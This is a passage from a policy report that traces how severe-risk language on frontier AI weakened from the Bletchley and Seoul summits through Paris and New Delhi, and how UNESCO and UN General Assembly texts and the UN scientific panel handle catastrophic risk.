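China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and, like the other countries there, agreed to support an international scientific report on frontier AI. It was not part of the smaller group behind the testing statement. Ritchie and colleagues write that China "refrained from signing" the Seoul Declaration, which suggests a refusal. But according to CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministerial session, and the declaration came from the leaders' session, so China's absence from it is little evidence of its views on frontier risk.

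China did take part in the ministerial session, but it did not sign the ministerial statement. The UK government confirmed that Chinese representatives joined the discussions in person, and left China out of its list of signatories. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists China among the participants but not among those that adopted the text. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that Chinese representatives signed ministerial and business statements. The official lists contradict this report on the ministerial statement, though one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

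| Text | Who agreed to it | Chinese government | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | 3 |
| Safety testing statement, 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and companies | Not among the participants | 3 |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not invited to the session | 0, or 1 on a generous reading |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Not invited to the session | 0 |
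| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | Does not apply | 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Took part, did not sign | 3 |

### A broader agenda with more specific risks

The Seoul ministerial statement covered more subjects than the Bletchley Declaration without weakening the provisions on severe risk. It stayed at level 3 and was more specific about weapons, loss of control and what governments would do next. This counts against the idea that added subjects push out severe-risk provisions. The number of signatories hardly changed, so a larger group can't have hidden the effect of the broader agenda. Ministers gave each subject its own section, with six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Because a declaration has no fixed length, they could add new subjects without cutting old ones.

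China's absence complicates this comparison. If China was the least enthusiastic participant, its absence may have allowed the others to write stronger clauses, and the broader agenda may have made no difference. Or the clauses may have come first, and China may have declined to sign because of them. Other conditions also favoured strong wording, as the UK was still a host and scientists had just published the interim version of the report that governments had backed at Bletchley. The agenda had also grown less than Yoon's speech suggests, since the Bletchley signatories had already written about development, public services and the digital divide.

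The leaders' declaration is better evidence that a broad agenda crowds out severe risk. Ten like-minded countries and the EU added innovation and inclusivity to their text and named no severe risk, although the same group had promised tests for critical dangers six months earlier. Reluctance from countries outside the group, such as China, cannot explain the omission, because China was absent both times. A division of labour between the two days may explain it. Ministers wrote that they were turning the leaders' three priorities into "actionable items", and they put the detail about severe risk in their own statement.

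## What happened to that language at Paris and New Delhi?

The ministers who met in Seoul hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the third summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier. The hosts had also widened the agenda again. In *The Paris Summit*, Torchio (2025) describes it as covering AI's political, cultural, social and economic effects.

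### Safety as one of five tracks in Paris

Safety shared one of the summit's five tracks with trust and security, and was one item among many in the track on global governance. Singh and Verdier report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the working group they co-chaired met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group tried to map the whole field, including technical standards, ethics guidelines and safety frameworks.

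Delegations received a near-final text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), three days before the summit. The governance paragraph changed after that, but the safety paragraph barely changed, so governments had probably finished bargaining over safety by then.

The signatories listed six priorities. The word "safe" appears in the second, as one of seven adjectives for the kind of AI they wanted. They then named projects to deliver on these priorities, none of which concerned frontier AI: a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs.

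The safety paragraph comes near the end and takes up about 70 of the statement's 800 words. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (the reliability of what people read and see).

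The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. The signatories praised the two earlier summits but repeated none of their warnings, so the text doesn't mention catastrophic harm, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A government could commend Bletchley in this way without accepting anything agreed there. The statement is at level 0 on the strength scale, or at level 1, the same as the Seoul leaders' declaration, if a reference to the earlier commitments counts as a mention of severe risk.

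### The missed deadline on thresholds

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* had called the planned thresholds "red lines" in its headline. The Paris statement contains no proposals for them, no new deadline and no explanation for the delay. The "voluntary commitments" that the signatories noted are most naturally read as the ones companies had made. Even if the phrase also covered the ministers' plan, the signatories only noted the plan and did not advance it.

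France was one of the governments that had made the promise, and as host it was well placed to put at least a progress report into the text. The promise was loosely worded, which made it easy to drop. Officials may have continued the work elsewhere, such as in the AI safety institutes.

### Why the UK and the US refused

About 60 governments signed in Paris, including China's and India's. The UK and the US did not, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to Law Gazette.

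The UK government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Baroness Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. Downing Street denied following the US. The UK did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the environmental theme was probably not the obstacle.

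The national security complaint comes close to one about missing severe-risk language, since a government worried about AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks might well describe its concern that way. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* reported that a Downing Street spokesman also spoke of the need "to ensure safety is baked into AI from the outset". But the government didn't mention frontier models, catastrophic harm or the missing thresholds in any of these explanations. The spokesman also said that the declaration didn't reflect the UK's positions on "opportunity", which suggests a different concern. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The best reason to doubt that the UK was holding out for stronger language on severe risk is that a year later, in New Delhi,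 it endorsed a text that had even less on the subject.

The US gave no official reasons. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reports that American officials had raised concerns about the wording, which reportedly included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". In his speech to the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and he wanted policies for growth to come before safety. Nothing suggests that the US would have signed a text with stronger warnings, and Vance's speech suggests that it would not have.

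American reluctance is therefore a weak explanation for why the Paris statement left out a warning about severe risk. The hosts kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, so they had not written it to suit the new US administration. They could have included a warning, but chose to emphasise other subjects.

### Seven pillars in New Delhi

India organised its summit around seven pillars, which it called chakras:

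- human capital, meaning skills and training
- access to AI for social empowerment
- trustworthy AI
- energy efficiency
- science
- "democratizing AI resources", or making computing power and other inputs cheaper and easier to get
- economic growth and social good

A working group prepared each pillar, with India in the chair and other countries as co-chairs. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the group on safe and trusted AI, and Brazil and Japan were his co-chairs. The group consisted of governments and international organisations, with no companies, as he explains in an interview, Singh and Ravindran (2026), in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*

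Ravindran rejects the view that India sidelined safety. He estimates that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters", but that category is too wide to show how many were about safety. His better argument is that opening with a tiny probability of human extinction is the wrong way to frame the subject in countries where AI could improve basic health care and schooling. He also counts job losses as a safety issue, though they fall outside this report's definition of severe risk.

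Participants at side events in New Delhi talked a good deal about the severe risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyber operations and loss of control, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a report by the consultancy DGA Group. Political and business leaders largely left these subjects out of their main public discussions, and governments left them out of the declaration.

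### "Secure and Trusted AI", phrase by phrase

The final text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section for each pillar. Most sections have a sentence or two on why the subject matters, followed by a reference to a voluntary initiative. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about 890 words. The section closest to severe risk is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

The New Delhi passage begins with the statement that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is foundational to building trust and maximising benefits. The signatories in Paris had used a more familiar phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy". The drafters in New Delhi left out "safe" and added "robust", which usually describes a system that keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Their sentence gives trust and economic benefit as the reasons for wanting such systems and does not mention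 preventing harm.

The next clause closely resembles a sentence from the first summit in structure but has little of its content. In the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, the signatories affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The endorsers in New Delhi noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If the drafters started from the Bletchley wording, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "remains important", and dropped the reference to actions to address the risks.

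"Security aspects" is vague. It might cover attacks on a model, such as the theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work), or attacks carried out with a model's help. The words that follow, "security in AI systems", make the first reading more likely, but governments could still disagree about whether the phrase includes AI-assisted bioweapons, depending on whether they care about that risk.

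The endorsers then recognised the importance of three kinds of response. The first, "industry-led voluntary measures", leaves the initiative with companies. The second is "technical solutions", but the endorsers did not say which problems these should solve. The third is "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest", and the word "appropriate" lets each government regulate as much or as little as it wants. No government promised to test a model, although at Bletchley 10 countries and the EU had planned to do so.

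At the end of the section, the endorsers recognised "the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, along with a guidance note. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, the framework for the Commons covers evaluation tools and resources for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some of these could help with severe risks, but Singh and Ravindran discuss the Commons mainly as a repository for places where money or data is scarce, and Ravindran says it did not receive enough funding to develop its own tools. Twenty-two countries endorsed the guidance note, and he believes almost none would have if it had been prescriptive.

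The declaration's description of the Commons mentions no risks, so this new platform does not raise the New Delhi text above level 0.

### When the wording changed

The version that the Council of the EU sent to delegations on 10 February 2026 already has the final wording of the whole "Secure and Trusted AI" section. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), the next version, dated 13 February, has identical text. Before publication, the editors corrected a few errors, changing "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", and added the endorsers.

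The draft of 10 February is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but it doesn't seem to be public. The negotiation involving the EU was short. The Council of the European Union's notice, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), is dated 15 January. It was on a working party's agenda a week later, less than three weeks before the revised draft. If the first draft contained a severe-risk clause, governments probably removed it in that period.

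Earlier documents from the Indian preparations show that some wording did change. On 9 December 2025 the Indian government announced a conference in Chennai to examine how to establish an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South", with shared datasets, benchmarks and governance resources (Press Information Bureau, *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*, 2025). By 10 February the commons had been renamed the Trusted AI Commons. DGA Group says the change took place "during negotiations" and that some provisions seem to have been softened "under external pressure", but does not say who applied the pressure.

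The names of two pillars changed in a similar way. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists "safe and trusted AI" and "inclusion for social empowerment" among the seven working groups. The corresponding headings in the declaration are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". DGA Group points out that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, does not appear in the final text.

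The drafters more likely removed the words to satisfy another government than on India's own initiative. India had been using "safety" in its own announcements two months earlier, and its prime minister was still speaking of inclusivity at the summit. The US is the obvious candidate, since it had reportedly objected to "inclusive" in Paris and openly criticised a focus on safety, although no available draft or statement shows that it asked for these changes. India might still have made them all itself. Ravindran argues that trust is broader than safety because people must also be able to see that a system is safe, which could justify the new name for the Commons.

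### How many governments endorsed the declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). Other reports give figures from 86 to 91 because they are earlier or count differently. The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) counts 88 endorsers on 21 February, made up of 86 countries and two organisations. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Colombia was probably the last to join, since it is on the ministry's list but not among the names in either news report.

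### How the US could sign

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the same speech, published by the White House as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

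The New Delhi declaration contained little for Kratsios to reject. It does not use the word "governance", and its endorsers created no authority, accepted no obligations and wrote of "respecting national sovereignty". It also omits the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had supported and which was one of the forums Kratsios accused of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". Kratsios did accept that governments need policy frameworks to "safeguard the public interest", which is very close to the wording of the declaration's "Secure and Trusted AI" section. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* highlights his support for domestic rules alongside his rejection of global ones.

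The US also had reasons to please the host. In his speech, Kratsios announced several programmes to help other countries buy American AI. On the Friday of the summit, the US signed a separate declaration with India, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). India delayed releasing the main declaration by a day to collect more signatures.

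In his speech, Kratsios advised other countries against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic", which fits poorly with the decision to sign a text that has no obligations and could be described the same way. By contrast, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) linked the EU's endorsement of the text to "strengthening global AI governance". The wording was vague enough for both the US and the EU to sign without giving anything up.

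### Four summits compared

The largest fall on the strength scale came between Seoul and Paris, before India took over as host. A shortage of space doesn't explain the change from Paris to New Delhi, because the New Delhi passage on security has about 100 words and the Paris passage on safety has about 70.

The Paris and New Delhi texts seem to have lost their severe-risk language for different reasons. Paris produced projects on new subjects but only a paragraph of thanks on safety, and the most reluctant government did not sign. That fits the crowding-out claim fairly well. The New Delhi declaration dropped "safety" along with "inclusive", "sustainable" and "human rights", which are terms from the broad agenda that appear in the Paris statement. If other subjects had simply displaced safety, their vocabulary should have survived. A better explanation for New Delhi is that the text was cut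 back to what the least enthusiastic government would accept.

The table uses the ministerial statement for Seoul because it had more signatories and stronger language than the leaders' declaration. Subjects are the main themes or headings in each text. Lengths are approximate, and the counts of "risk" include "risks". For Seoul, the length and the first two word counts are minimums.

| Text | Length in words | Subjects | Who agreed | "risk" | "safety" | "catastrophic" | Level |
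|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 1,100 | 1 main subject | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Over 1,200 | 3 | 27 countries and the EU | Over 10 | Over 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 800 | 6 | About 60 governments | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0, or 1 on a generous reading |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 890 | 7 | 90 countries and 2 organisations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

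## What do UN General Assembly and UNESCO texts say about severe risk?

The main UN texts on civilian AI had no warnings about severe risk comparable to those that the summit declarations dropped within two years. Their negotiators wrote mostly about human rights, development and the gap between rich and poor countries, and described danger in general terms. But they also created a standing panel that can study severe risk, which no summit declaration had done.

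### Life-and-death decisions in UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's members adopted their Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It applies to every area of AI within the agency's mandate and every stage of a system's life, from research to "disassembly and termination", according to the agency's flyer, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its advice covers eleven policy areas, including gender, culture, the environment and health.

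Severe risk is not one of those areas. The closest passage concerns proportionality, the principle that an AI system should do no more than a legitimate aim requires. Under this passage, "final human determination should apply" if a decision would be hard to reverse or could lead to someone's death. It also rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) describes as an explicit ban. In the section on human oversight, members added that "as a rule" nobody should cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary lists this rule alongside calls for impact assessments, audits and whistle-blower protection.

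These clauses would apply when people choose to hand over a decision, such as when a hospital lets software decide which patient gets the last ventilator. They don't cover loss of control as the ministers in Seoul described it, in which a system gets around its safeguards without anyone choosing to hand over anything. The Recommendation also does not mention how many lives might be at stake. It belongs at level 0 on the strength scale.

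Other subjects probably didn't push severe risk out of this text, because governments had not yet made frontier models a subject of diplomacy when they negotiated it. Some researchers had been warning about loss of control for years. But the expert group's earliest version, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), is dated 15 May 2020, two weeks before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, and governments approved a negotiated text in June 2021. UNESCO's members were already worried about overreacting, though. In the preamble, UNESCO notes that dealing with risks "should not hamper innovation and development", a concern that came up again in New Delhi.

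UNESCO has since produced two main tools to help countries apply the Recommendation. Governments use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to review their own laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. The Ethical Impact Assessment is a set of questions about a particular system, mainly for public bodies that plan to buy or use it. An official could use it to find out whether a benefits algorithm discriminates against some applicants, but not whether a frontier model could help someone make a nerve agent. In November 2025, UNESCO's members adopted their next recommendation on the ethics of a technology, which covers neurotechnology, and left the AI text unchanged.

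### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, by consensus on 21 March 2024, according to 王 (2026), *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, a repost of a Chinese news agency's report. The United States led the resolution, which concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it.

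One long paragraph of the resolution's preamble lists what could go wrong if people design or use AI improperly or maliciously. Most of the list concerns slower development, wider digital divides, discrimination, unreliable information and invasions of privacy. It ends by adding that such use could increase the risk of accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". Accidents and misuse are two of the usual three causes of severe risk, but the list does not specify how much harm either could do, and it omits the third, loss of control. The resolution is at level 0, or level 1 on a generous reading.

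In the operative part, the Assembly encouraged governments to find, test for and reduce risks before anyone deploys an AI system. This passage resembles the Bletchley plans for testing, but it applies to AI systems in general and, unlike those plans, does not mention critical dangers to national security.

The same US administration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and, less than five months later, led the General Assembly resolution, so a change of government can't explain why only the declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm. The declaration had 29 participants, while the Assembly has 193 members. American diplomats may have expected some states to refuse stronger wording, or they may have thought severe risk belonged at the summits and development at the Assembly. The choice of subject, which is in the resolution's title, came before any bargaining over clauses.

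China led the next resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support. It calls for international cooperation on capacity-building so that developing countries can share in the benefits of AI. It mentions no severe risk and is at level 0. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration eight months earlier, so its choice of subject resembles the American one.

### The Global Digital Compact

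The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 covers far more than AI. Sweden and Zambia led the talks, and governments agreed on five objectives. The fifth is AI governance, and the others include connecting more people to the internet, sharing the digital economy more widely and governing data.

Some organisations had wanted a sharper focus on danger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, consulted 41 people from 25 organisations, including DeepMind and the Carnegie Endowment. The institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) sets out their proposals, which included a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to analyse "the most important AI challenges". They also wanted states to consider banning machines from controlling the launch of nuclear weapons.

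The Compact includes a version of the scientific body, though the consultation was only one of several sources for the idea. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, trace the idea to the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which recommended it in 2024. The Compact does not include the nuclear proposal, which would have fallen outside its scope because governments limited it to "the non-military domain".

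Negotiators introduced the phrase "new risks for humanity" while revising the Compact. Governments kept it in the adopted text and strengthened it by adding that some of these risks "are not yet fully known". But they narrowed the task of the panel that would study the risks, removing its contribution to mitigation measures.

The Compact's phrase "risks for humanity" suggests large-scale harm, but the sentence it appears in is about emerging technologies as a whole and mentions no weapon, cyberattack or loss of control. The Compact is at level 0, or level 1 if the phrase counts as a mention.

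### How the panel's mandate got shorter

Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 gave a working mandate to the panel promised in the Compact. The Compact had called for "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". The facilitators' United Nations outline of February 2025 repeated this formula and added early warnings and an assessment of "capabilities", both of which later drafts lack. This history suggests that the additions may have been dropped because they went beyond the Compact's wording, rather than because of opposition to addressing severe risk.

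*Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, shows that by 15 May the mandate's wording was again close to the Compact's, apart from the limit to existing research. Negotiators may therefore have dropped "capabilities" simply because they returned to agreed language.

But some language that governments had already agreed on was dropped. In the Compact, they had also promised to "assess the future directions" of AI, and the outline used the same phrase to describe horizon scanning, but the adopted resolution omits it. The Compact's wording on compatible rules and human oversight does reappear, almost unchanged, among the subjects for the yearly Dialogue. Governments kept the agreed language they had an interest in defending, and apparently nobody insisted on the passage about future directions.

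The order of the changes counts against a simple version of the claim that other subjects crowded out severe risk. Capacity-building was the subject most likely to do so, and the ICC copy of the zero draft shows that the panel was to identify gaps in capacity-building. By May the drafters had removed that task from the mandate, along with "capabilities", so they seem to have been trimming the mandate in general. Capacity-building did expand later in the list of subjects for the Dialogue, from two words in the draft of 4 June to a full clause on training, access and high-performance computing in the UN General Assembly draft of 24 June, but the early warnings had already been gone for three months.

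Governments also argued about who would control the panel. In May the facilitators proposed a "Plenary on AI", a new Assembly body that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work, and a committee of 20 to appoint the panel's members. They dropped both in June. The Group of 77 and China still would not support the draft and wanted the new institutions to prioritise helping developing countries write their own AI policies, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) by GPD, a human rights organisation that followed the talks.

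The next revision let the panel's members form working groups and consult outside experts, and they would report to the Assembly up to twice a year instead of once. Since May, the text had also let them publish briefs on any theme they consider necessary. These are ordinary procedural provisions, but they allow the panel to set up a group on biological misuse, for example, without asking any government.

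### What "non-prescriptive" excludes

Under the final mandate, the panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that the word "non-prescriptive" was added on 4 June 2025.

The IPCC works under nearly the same rule. Its 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C found that staying within that limit would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by around 2050. It did not tell governments to make that cut, but many adopted the date as a target. Similarly, the AI panel could report that a certain kind of model gives real help to people trying to make a pathogen, or that developers' safeguards often fail. It could also compare outcomes in countries with and without compulsory testing. It could not recommend that governments delay the release of such models, or propose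 a threshold above which they should.

The panel's restriction to existing research may matter more. Much of the best evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from tests inside companies and government institutes, and some of it is secret. The IPCC also relies on existing research, but climate scientists publish most of theirs. The AI panel has no mandate to test models or demand anyone's results, so it could be late on the developments that the outline had proposed it should warn about.

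It is unclear which governments asked for the word "non-prescriptive", because the published drafts don't attribute changes. The Group of 77 and China wanted member states to lead AI governance, and a panel that leaves policy to them would fit that aim. But they rejected the draft that introduced the word, so it was not enough to satisfy them.

### What the limit to civilian AI excludes

The other main restriction, to the "non-military domain", is easier to trace. The American-led resolution of March 2024 applied only to AI in that domain, and so did the Compact. When the facilitators put the phrase into the UN General Assembly draft of 4 June 2025, they used it to describe the Compact. Someone must have pressed to extend it later to the panel and the Dialogue. The drafts don't show who, but by then the restriction had been agreed language for more than a year.

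Some of the excluded military uses, such as AI in nuclear command, could contribute to the deaths of millions of people. But most of the severe risks from frontier AI that governments described at Bletchley and Seoul begin with civilian AI. For example, a terrorist could get help with a chemical weapon from a commercial chatbot, or a company could lose control of its own model.

The difficult cases are dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. GPD warned that the restriction might exclude many of them. If an army licensed a commercial model to plan operations, the panel could presumably still assess the model because millions of civilians also used it, but a government that disliked the findings could object that some of the model's uses were military.

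### Military AI in separate resolutions

The Assembly's texts on civilian AI exclude military uses, which it handles in separate texts. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a resolution from December 2024, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". In the military texts, governments discuss dangers that the civilian texts leave out, and they decide by vote.

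The Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a report under that resolution in June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI, lists loss of human control, unintended escalation and misuse among the report's core concerns. Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. "Loss of control" has a narrower meaning here than it had in Seoul. It mostly refers to commanders who no longer make the decision to use force, and much less to a system that resists correction. The conclusions are Guterres's own, and no government had to accept them.

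In December 2025 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on the subject, with these results according to Bruun and colleagues:

| Resolution | Led by | For | Against | Abstained | What it added to the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/57, autonomous weapons | Austria | 164 | 6 | 7 | Less: it encourages further exchanges, where the 2024 text had ordered two days of talks |
| 80/58, military AI | The Netherlands and South Korea | 167 | 5 | 5 | More: it orders three days of exchanges in Geneva, where the 2024 text had asked for states' views |

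The US voted against both resolutions, but both passed. It had voted for the autonomous weapons resolution a year earlier, and Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration was probably part of the reason for the switch. Both resolutions have a narrow subject, yet one became weaker and the other stronger, so a narrow agenda is not enough to keep a text strong. On autonomous weapons, governments seem to have been waiting for separate expert talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms control treaty.

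Those talks work by consensus and ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from major arms producers such as the US and Russia had weakened the text, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The talks had a single subject, a specialised forum and more than ten years of discussion, but these were not enough to overcome the objections. Underdal's law would predict that result regardless of the agenda.

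### A divided vote in November 2026

Consensus on civilian AI has also weakened. In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, where all members discuss economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

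The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development, and it addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue. Neither news report mentions severe risk, either as a subject of the draft or as a reason to oppose it. The US objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft would prejudge a separate UN process on digital policy, and Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador told Sputnik that the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future.

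The committee decided 12 of its 13 texts by recorded vote that day, so the vote on this one was not unusual. But it shows that leaving mentions of severe risk out of a text does not guarantee agreement.

### A weak text can create a useful body

The table covers the texts on civilian AI. It omits the military resolutions because they deal with how armed forces use AI of any kind, whereas the scale measures wording on frontier AI.

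| Text | Who led the work | Main subject | Closest wording to severe risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | UNESCO's expert group, then its members | Ethics of AI | People should make life-and-death decisions, "as a rule" | 0 |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | AI for sustainable development | Accidents and "threats from malicious actors" | 0, or 1 on a generous reading |
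| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | Capacity-building | No severe risk named | 0 |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia | Digital cooperation | "New risks for humanity" | 0, or 1 on a generous reading |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | The AI panel and Dialogue | "Opportunities, risks and impacts" | 0 |

Every one of these texts is worded more weakly than the Bletchley Declaration. But the strength scale grades only wording, so it doesn't account for the fact that the Assembly created a permanent institution and the Bletchley signatories did not. The word "risks" in resolution 79/325 is general enough to cover both a biased hiring tool and an engineered pandemic, and the panel's members decide how much attention each deserves.

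General wording probably made the panel easier to accept. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the main groups of states praised different things, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but would not give up on capacity-building. Denmark, for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence. Neither mentioned catastrophic harm in the summarised statements. A clause about it would have given governments one more thing to dispute, and might have forced a vote on the resolution, which the Assembly adopted without one.

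Vague wording did not keep the panel safe from opposition. The US let the resolution pass in August 2025 but rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council a month later. In early 2026 an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", Newsday reported. Washington objected to the UN having such a role at all, so softer language about risk would not have satisfied it. The Assembly's ability to appoint the panel's members by a vote, which a summit host does not have, protected the panel.

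The drawback of a general mandate is that if the panel spent three years on farming and education and ignored severe risk, no government could say it had failed to do its job. In its review of the Compact, which begins in the 2027–28 session, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on the same terms. Until then, how much attention the panel gives to severe risk depends largely on its members. The United Nations (2026) announced before the first Dialogue in July that one of the co-chairs is Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety that governments had backed at Bletchley.

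## What did the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel do with catastrophic risk?

The General Assembly's resolution on the AI panel and the Global Dialogue does not name any severe risks, so the people who ran the two bodies had to decide how much attention to give them. In July 2026 the panel's scientists warned governments of possible "catastrophic outcomes". In September the Dialogue's co-chairs listed four areas where they saw views converging, and severe risk was not among them.

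### What people asked for before the Dialogue

The Global Dialogue's co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN. Six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. It gives the order of priorities but no scores, so the size of the gap between governments and the other groups is unclear.

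The ranking probably comes from the ninth question on the consultation form, where respondents chose which themes from the Assembly's resolution were priorities for urgent action. The OECD (2026) reproduced the question in its submission. The United Nations page on the Dialogue lists seven themes, including capacity gaps, human rights and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems", but none names a severe risk. An organisation worried about engineered pandemics and one worried about biased welfare software would both have chosen the safe AI theme, so the ranking doesn't show how many respondents had catastrophe in mind.

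Some respondents used terms associated with catastrophic risk but clearly meant something else. The Global South Alliance (2026), a civil society coalition, asked the Dialogue to agree on "AI red lines", a phrase campaigners often use for catastrophic dangers. The alliance wanted the lines to mark uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy and the well-being of society.

### What the panel wrote about catastrophe

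The panel's 40 members wrote their first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in about three months. They warn that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They say this could happen if people with little expertise used AI to do harm in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, or if people lost control of highly autonomous systems.

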